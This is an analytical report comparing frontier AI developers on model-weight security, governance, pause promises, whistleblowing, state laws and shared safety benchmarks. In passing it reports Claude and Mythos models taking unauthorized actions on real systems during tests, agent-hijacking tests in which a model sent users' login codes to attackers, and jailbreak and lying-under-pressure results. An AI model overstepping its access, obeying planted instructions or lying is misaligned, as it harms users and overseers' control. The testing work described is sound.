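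Anthropic still deserves some credit for going first, when it couldn't know whether its rivals would follow. It also waited much longer than Google before offering the public a model of the same class. But defenders probably needed the delay more in April, when they had never used such a model, than in October, when some had already spent six months fixing the flaws Mythos could find.

Business models explain more of the gap between these three companies and the open-weight developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models, so they would have commercial reasons to keep the weights secret even if the models were harmless. Moonshot attracts users partly by giving its weights away. Whether a model is open or closed therefore does not by itself show how careful its developer is. Additional limits that a company accepts within its usual business model are better evidence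 of care.

By that standard, Moonshot's cuts made a difference. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's open model on the hacking test, but would have scored higher without them. Moonshot probably gave up little by making the cuts, though, since K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot also announced them about a week after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot presented the cuts as its own decision, but a company expecting such a law would have had reason to make them anyway.

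## Protection of model weights and company security

Limits on who may use a model work only as long as nobody steals its weights. Theft is also a cheap way to get a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the public policy research organization RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

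Outsiders can compare developers less on security than on any other safety practice, partly because describing defenses in detail helps attackers. The Future of Life Institute cannot compare spending on weight protection, so it looks instead at how companies assess the hacking risks their models create, which is a different subject.

Wang and colleagues did score weight security in their study of promises to the White House, based on whether companies had published evidence of three practices:

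| | Security practices for weights | Program to detect insider threats | Access only for staff who need it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

The study gives two different mean scores for its sixteen companies. The abstract reports 17%, with eleven companies at zero, but the detailed results show 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets all three points in the detailed results and none in the abstract. The frontier developers' scores are the same in both.

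These scores are a weak measure of security itself. Google got half as many points as Anthropic, yet in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) described Google as a company most people look to as a leader in the field. AI Lab Watch also rated Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI on extreme security. Meta got zero partly because its main model, Llama, was then open-weight, so it had no secret weights to protect after release.

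### RAND's five security levels

Companies and researchers often describe security using RAND's five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for five kinds of attacker. It then assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method that defense blocks.

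| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
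| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight layers |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a detailed standard for that level.

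The experts largely agreed on what the first two levels should contain but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND also warns that deciding which real systems meet a level is difficult and even controversial, and it offers its lists as guidance rather than a standard. Two inspectors with full access to the same company could therefore reasonably assign it different levels.

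### What the developers promise and report

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put its ASL-3 standard in place to protect model weights from non-state attackers. The measures include requiring two people to authorize certain actions and limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which slows the copying of very large files.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is weaker against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3. Stopping insiders is a main purpose of SL3. But in the month it announced ASL-3 security, Anthropic revised its standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, from the threats it must protect against. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the earlier version.

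In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It thinks developers will probably need security of about SL4 once their models can replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but does not promise to do it alone.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of completing a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic's staff, board and trust can read the full roadmap, but the public version leaves out some details that could help attackers. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which might be months before the improvements are due.

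One of Anthropic's more ambitious projects tests how AI development would work under extreme security. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the project's physical security. This is evidence that work is under way, but all of it comes from Anthropic.

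In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework assigned a RAND security level to each capability threshold, ranging from SL2 to SL4 for models that could do AI research almost without people. These levels were also recommendations, and the framework gave few details of how the company would meet them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar views of how much security automated research would need, but neither firmly promised to provide it.

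OpenAI commits to adding security controls for its most dangerous models, those that reach the "Critical" level in its framework or that it expects to reach it. It must add the controls during development, even if it never releases the model. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, praises this rule but finds the details vague or missing. The rule already applies to GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. Without a stated security level or list of controls, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI has done enough.

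Meta's and xAI's frameworks also cover weight security, though xAI did very poorly in SaferAI's risk treatment category, which includes weight security. No known published inspection confirms the RAND level of any of the five developers' defenses.

### The incident record

The best-known incidents range from stolen documents to complete models:

| Year | Developer | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta | The weights of a language model leaked online |
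| 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker reportedly got into the internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology |
| 2024 | Mistral | A model close to GPT-4's performance leaked |
| 2024 | Google | It became public that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | A misconfigured website system revealed Mythos Preview early |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code |
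| April 2026 | Anthropic | An unauthorized group used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access |

The two leaks of model weights, at Meta and Mistral, are the most serious kind of security failure here, because neither company could take the model back. But both companies released many models openly, so the leaks expanded public access less than a leak from OpenAI or Anthropic would have.

The April 2026 incident undermined Anthropic's staged release. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to selected partners. Unauthorized use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights. The essay concludes from the three incidents that Anthropic's basic security is poor. This may be too harsh a judgment of how Anthropic protects its weights, which none of the incidents directly tested. But RAND stresses that strong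 defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for gaps elsewhere, and a company that makes simple mistakes with its website and contractors may also make them in more important places.

Thieves may also want a company's research methods, which let a rival improve its own models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five separate security levels for this kind of knowledge. Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation. OpenAI lost knowledge in its 2023 breach, as Google did in the theft there.

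Developers' security also has to keep their own models contained. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. An outside company's test environment had given them internet access by mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Five days later, Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet in an AISI test. In all of these tests, the models were deliberately run without hacking safeguards. The incidents did not involve stolen weights, but they show that an ordinary configuration error can become more dangerous when the model is good at hacking.

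### Why counting incidents misleads

Anthropic has three entries in the table for 2026 and Google has none, but this does not show that Anthropic is less secure. Suppose one company faces 40 serious attacks a year and stops 90% of them. It suffers four breaches, of which it detects and discloses three. Another company faces ten attacks and stops half. It suffers five breaches but discloses only one. An attack on the second company is five times as likely to succeed, yet that company has a third as many public incidents.

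Well-known models attract more attacks and more press attention. Mythos Preview was the most talked-about model of the spring, so people had more reason to seek access to it and journalists had more reason to write about it. A developer's candor also affects which incidents become public. The July test incidents are public partly because Anthropic reported them.

The absence of xAI and the Chinese developers from the table is even weaker evidence that they are secure. DeepSeek, for example, left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet in January 2025, until outside researchers found it.

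The worst attacks are the least likely to become public. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never been revealed. Most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. A state that copied a frontier model's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of a reported theft could mean either that a developer has excellent security or that it failed to detect a theft.

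### Independent evidence

The closest thing to an outside rating is the opinion of people who work with the companies. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people on reaching SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 work, while others were much further behind. She did not say which companies were at which level, and noted that nobody had stated the levels publicly. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3. Security may have improved, or the two estimates may reflect different judgments.

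A company can also be at several security levels at once. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on weight security. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, one measure in the report, allowing only approved software to run, belongs to SL4. Another, limiting outgoing data, falls short of SL4 because Anthropic enforces the limit in the network rather than in hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

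Certificates provide some evidence of basic competence. RAND includes US government security standards among the requirements for SL3 and SL4, but only as one item on a long list. A company can therefore hold a respected certificate and still be unable to stop a determined state. RAND notes that foreign agencies can get into US critical infrastructure, even though its operators have their own security requirements.

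Automated outside scans can find outdated software on a company's public websites. In early 2024, such scans found known problems on about 40% of the sites they covered. But they can't show how many employees can copy the model weights or whether anyone would notice if one did.

Audits could tell outsiders much more. RAND's requirements for SL3 include simulated attacks by an elite outside team, which has access to the company's designs and code and tests what an insider could do. If the same team tested several developers and published a broad result for each, outsiders could use the results to rank the developers without learning the details of their defenses. RAND has studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to find lessons for AI.

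Even Anthropic, the company most open about its security, has had little outside review so far. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but did not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

This evidence supports ranking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind only by how much they disclose, with Anthropic probably first, and not by how hard their weights are to steal. Thiergart's estimate suggests large differences somewhere in the industry, but she didn't name the weaker companies, so outsiders can't use it to choose between developers.

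If all the leading developers are near SL3, a capable state could probably steal a model from any of them, which would make the choice of developer matter less. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 30% risk. Suppose also that each developer has a 20% chance of having its model stolen, and that a thief would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If these risks are independent, the total risk rises to about 11% for the careful developer and about 34% for the careless one. Including theft therefore reduces the careless developer's risk from six times the careful one's to about three times.

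## Company governance and the power to stop a release

A company can find out that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, because the people who decide often have the most to gain from the launch. Some developers have therefore given people outside management a say, and several once promised to pause if their safeguards fell behind, but both protections have large gaps.

### Who can say no

| | Who decides on a release | Check from outside management |
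|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A trust elects most of the board and must approve some risk reports |
| OpenAI | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | None that the index's reviewers could identify |
| Meta | Management | None in its framework |
| xAI | Nobody named in its framework | None in its framework |
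| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Management | Chinese regulators |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust need to approve the risk report only if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

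An outside check makes sense there, because the argument that "someone else would do it anyway" is easy to abuse. But Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with every model, so a release between two reports might never need the Trust's approval. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who would ensure that management gets the required approvals, and how management, the board and the Trust would settle a disagreement.

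The Trust's main power is to elect a majority of the board. Its appointees became the majority in April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose new trustees in consultation with the company. In October the Trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

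The Trust would usually have to persuade or replace the directors to stop a launch that the chief executive wanted, and they would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra four days after SecureBio's final report, and a trust would struggle to act that fast. The Trust is better suited to removing reckless managers than to blocking a particular model.

Anthropic's founders also have a lot of power. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it created a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds this share and can use it to elect every director the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

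This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, but outsiders can do little if the founders want to speed up releases. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety throughout the company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan five months later, after critics had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Such control is hard to use, as the nonprofit's board found when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days because most of the staff had threatened to leave.

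OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are supposed to balance profit against the public good. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A company can also easily give up this kind of status. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI became a benefit corporation in 2023, quietly stopped being one in May 2024, and still described itself as one in court a year later.

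xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Either man could stop a dangerous release faster than any committee, but if he wanted the release, nobody inside the company could easily stop him. At Google DeepMind, the index's reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a release without the agreement of senior executives.

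Chinese regulators can suspend a service, remove it from app stores or revoke a company's license. This gives them a much stronger outside veto than a trust or a nonprofit committee has. But since China has no binding national rule on frontier risks, a company can't predict whether regulators would use these powers against a model that might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

Authority to stop a release is also of little use if the company can't afford the delay. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Losing a quarter's revenue would cost about an eighth of its cash, and customers would keep paying for older models during a delay. A pause of several years would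 be much harder, because Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

### Whistleblowing

If managers ignore a bad test result, their employees may be the only people who know. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute rated companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously:

| | Overall | Reporting channels | Protection | Investigation | Quality control | AI-specific rules |
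|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full policy. Google DeepMind and Meta got much of their scores from their survey answers, and xAI's score comes from a survey it completed for the previous edition. A company could therefore score well by describing its policy to the institute, even if outsiders can't read the policy.

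The three leaders' totals are almost the same, but their policies differ. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to update the employee on progress within three months, and Anthropic got no points for either. Anthropic got full marks for protecting staff who report that the company deceived regulators or outside evaluators, while OpenAI got 2 out of 10. No company got points for measuring whether its system works or for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

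Anthropic also scored zero for lacking a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Its July 2026 policy partly fills this gap by requiring that at least one recipient of any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer be a board member.

The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The clearest case is Meta, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, though it gave sexual discrimination as the reason. A Google DeepMind engineer says the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes his account. In 2021 Alibaba fired an employee who had publicly accused her manager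 of sexual assault.

None of these cases involved a warning about catastrophic risk, so they are only indirect evidence of how a company would respond to one. The index lists no retaliation case at Anthropic, which gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in 2024. It lists none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral either, but employees there may not have felt safe speaking publicly.

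### Promises to pause

The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause:

| | Earlier promise | Later version | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Firm promise to delay only in two situations, both dependent on rivals (2026) | A company that pauses alone lets less careful developers set the pace |
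| OpenAI | Stop developing a model if its risk is still "critical" after safeguards (2023) | May reduce safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones (2025) | The rival's release would raise the risk whatever OpenAI did |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards aren't ready (2024) | "Might" put them on hold, and may follow parts of its framework only if others do (2025) | Some safeguards protect society only if other developers adopt them |
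| Meta | Stop development if a model's risk is critical and Meta can't reduce it (2025) | Weaker, according to the index's reviewers (2026) | None reported in the index |

OpenAI can use its clause only if it announces the change, concludes that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far it can relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

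Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because its original promise had been the firmest. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, whose safety levels required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

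The current promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. What the company must do depends on its competitors:

| | All close competitors have strong safeguards | A close competitor doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained | The same |
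| **Competitors are close** | Delay until its safeguards match theirs | No promise to delay |

The bottom right cell is the most dangerous case and also the most likely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were only a few points apart on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it had a clear lead. Its other promises apply only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack enough information. If it doesn't know how careful a rival is, it has no firm duty to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

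Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. This is a reasonable point about total risk, since a lone pause might achieve little, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise.

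*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the LessWrong forum, acknowledges that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders go further and consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

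In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that every offer requires companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms they can verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end the pause. If the offers are sincere, a way to verify compliance could be more useful than a promise from another company.

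Conditions like these make which company is ahead less important. Suppose a careful company would run a 5% risk of catastrophe if all its rivals were careful but 15% if one was careless, and that the careless rival would run a 30% risk. Putting the careful company in the lead then reduces the risk from 30% to 15%, rather than to 5%. If the acceptable risk is 10%, neither company should proceed while the careless one is competing.

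However, a clause that allows weaker safeguards doesn't force a company to use them. Its leaders still decide, and the best evidence of what they would do is how they acted when they had to give something up to follow a principle.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the same week it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. It insisted on limits for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*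 (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic kept to its limits even though doing so lost it a powerful customer and led to a long legal fight. The refusal is also relevant to how a developer would let governments use a very powerful system that worked as intended, which safety scores mostly don't measure. But refusing didn't require Anthropic to slow its research, while keeping the promise it dropped that week might have. A company could be firm about how customers use its models and still take large risks to stay ahead.

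One of the index's reviewers praised Anthropic's "hard red lines" on surveillance, but the panel also criticized the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. The limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon therefore still allow its models to be used in lethal operations, possibly without the company's knowledge.

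Google made a comparable choice in 2018, when it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after its staff protested. Google has since dropped its ban on military uses, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints", and Mistral seeks defense contracts while disclaiming responsibility for how customers use its systems.

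These differences are real, but one public dispute can't show how the other companies would respond to the same pressure. Some may have negotiated limits privately, and the Pentagon may not have pushed all of them as hard. Google's reversal also shows that a company may not make the same sacrifice again years later, when its managers and competitors have changed.

### Laws as a common floor

Laws can limit how far a company falls behind on safety, whoever runs it. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027:

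| | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 |

New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Even that fine would be trivial for a company like Anthropic, which took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent. California's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small company with a very capable model can avoid them.

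California and Illinois also protect employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and provide monthly updates on the investigation. In mid-2026, months after California's law took effect, Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing its protocols for reporting AI-related risks. Meta may have been late, or it may have been adding to a channel that already met the law's requirements.

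The European Union's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the original signatories. The AI Act still applies to companies that have not signed if they offer their models in Europe.

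Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to its public record on safety. Mistral signed and got the lowest overall grade in the July 2026 index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. The code doesn't always require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full, so Mistral may have one that it has shown only to European officials.

Legal deadlines may lead companies to write more down. The five developers with fuller frameworks in the July 2026 index published or updated them as American and European deadlines approached. But the Future of Life Institute found that these documents sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

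The state laws mainly require a company to publish its own rules and follow them, and don't set a common limit on risk. A company whose framework lets it weaken its safeguards when a rival does could probably do so legally. The laws therefore make it harder for a developer to abandon its promises secretly, but they don't stop developers from lowering their standards together.

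## The same tests run on different developers' models

Researchers who give several companies' released models the same test can compare how the models behave rather than what the companies have published. On some of these tests, the gaps between developers are much larger than in the framework scores, but there are also large gaps between models from the same developer.

### Resistance to misuse

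In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI said it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though some took much longer to defeat than others. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. AISI did not name the companies. It thinks such differences depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses, because more capable models were hardly more robust.

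A system that holds out 40 times as long is not 40 times as safe, because someone who finds a way around a safeguard can share it, and others can then use it in very little time until the developer fixes the flaw. AISI also found that the same model could resist requests about biology much better than other harmful requests. Companies also choose which of their systems get the strongest safeguards, AISI found, so one good result is weak evidence about a company's other models.

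CAISI, the US government's testing center, found a very large gap between named developers in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

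CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using the American models. An older DeepSeek model tried to send an attacker the user's login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

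The US government had an interest in this result. The commerce secretary cited it when calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But a monitoring platform in China, run by Concordia AI, also ranked OpenAI and Anthropic highest. In the third quarter of 2025 it covered models from 15 developers, and one of its tests used 31 kinds of jailbreak. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that 40% of models scored above 80 on this test and 20% below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout.

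Concordia AI found that open-weight and closed models had similar safety scores overall, except in biology. Openness alone therefore probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's poor results. Chinese developers also differ from one another. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. Tailored attacks took longer to succeed on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, but less time than on closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American ones.

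In these safeguard tests, CAISI left on the separate filters that American developers run alongside their models. GLM-5.2 had no such filters, as would be the case on a user's own computer. The results show what an attacker would face with each model, but not how well each company trained its model to refuse, and Z.ai's own service might do better.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not refuse hacking tasks either. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full abilities, so the assessment can't show which developer had better safeguards.

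### Benchmarks in the AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected benchmark results for eight of the nine companies it graded. It had none for Meta's Muse Spark. In the first three columns below, higher scores are better, and in the last three, lower ones are:

| | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Lying under pressure | Attacks on agents | Dangerous virology questions |
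|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 17.1 | 44.5 | 42.3 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 9.9 | 41.5 | 84.0 |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 53.8 | 68.0 | 99.5 |
| xAI (Grok 4.3) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 48.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 |
| Z.ai (GLM 5.1) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 15.8 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen3.6 Max) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 38.5 | – | 99.5 |
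| DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 32.6 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Mistral (Large) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 58.6 | 90.9 | 100 |

HELM Safety combines five tests, mostly of how a model handles harmful requests. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy as well as safety. The institute calls the virology figures a refusal rate but treats lower figures as better, so they must be the percentage of questions the model did not refuse.

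Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did clearly better overall. OpenAI did better in four columns and Anthropic in two, but one of those two is virology, where Anthropic's model answered half as many dangerous questions. Google DeepMind did worse than both in every column, even though the index's panel gave all three companies the same grade for risk assessment. On the test of lying under pressure, Google DeepMind's score was more than three times as high as Anthropic's and close to Mistral's.

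Mistral is last or tied for last in every column. The order of the companies in the middle changes from test to test. For example, xAI has the same scores as Google DeepMind in the first three columns, but does much worse on attacks against agents and comes second on virology. The panel's overall ranking has a Spearman correlation of between 0.6 and 0.7 with each of the first three columns. The benchmarks partly support the panel's ranking, although the panel had seen these results.

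Alibaba did better than the institute had expected. It came first on HELM Safety, second on TrustLLM and level with Anthropic on AIR-Bench, despite an overall grade of D-. These benchmarks test a model's behavior, while the overall grade depends mostly on areas such as governance and published frameworks, where Alibaba is weak. Alibaba may also have trained its model on similar questions, since HELM Safety has been public since November 2024. But Alibaba's model refused almost none of the dangerous virology questions, which shows that a company can lead a general safety benchmark with almost no protection against a potentially catastrophic danger.

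Scoring rules affect some of the other gaps. AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so an overcautious model can do well on it. Z.ai's model came first on AIR-Bench but scored 0.46, the lowest of the eight, on a part of HELM Safety that tests the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Google DeepMind's HELM average leaves out a score of zero on a social bias test, and including it would lower the average from 0.87 to 0.70. Mistral's average includes its 0.14 on that test and would rise from 0.67 to about 0.8 without it. Such low scores on a multiple-choice test could come from the format of the answers rather than from prejudice.

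Different benchmarks can also produce very different rankings. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between them. For one pair of measures, the correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18, so an apparent trade-off disappeared in the larger sample. Comparisons of eight companies could easily produce similar false patterns.

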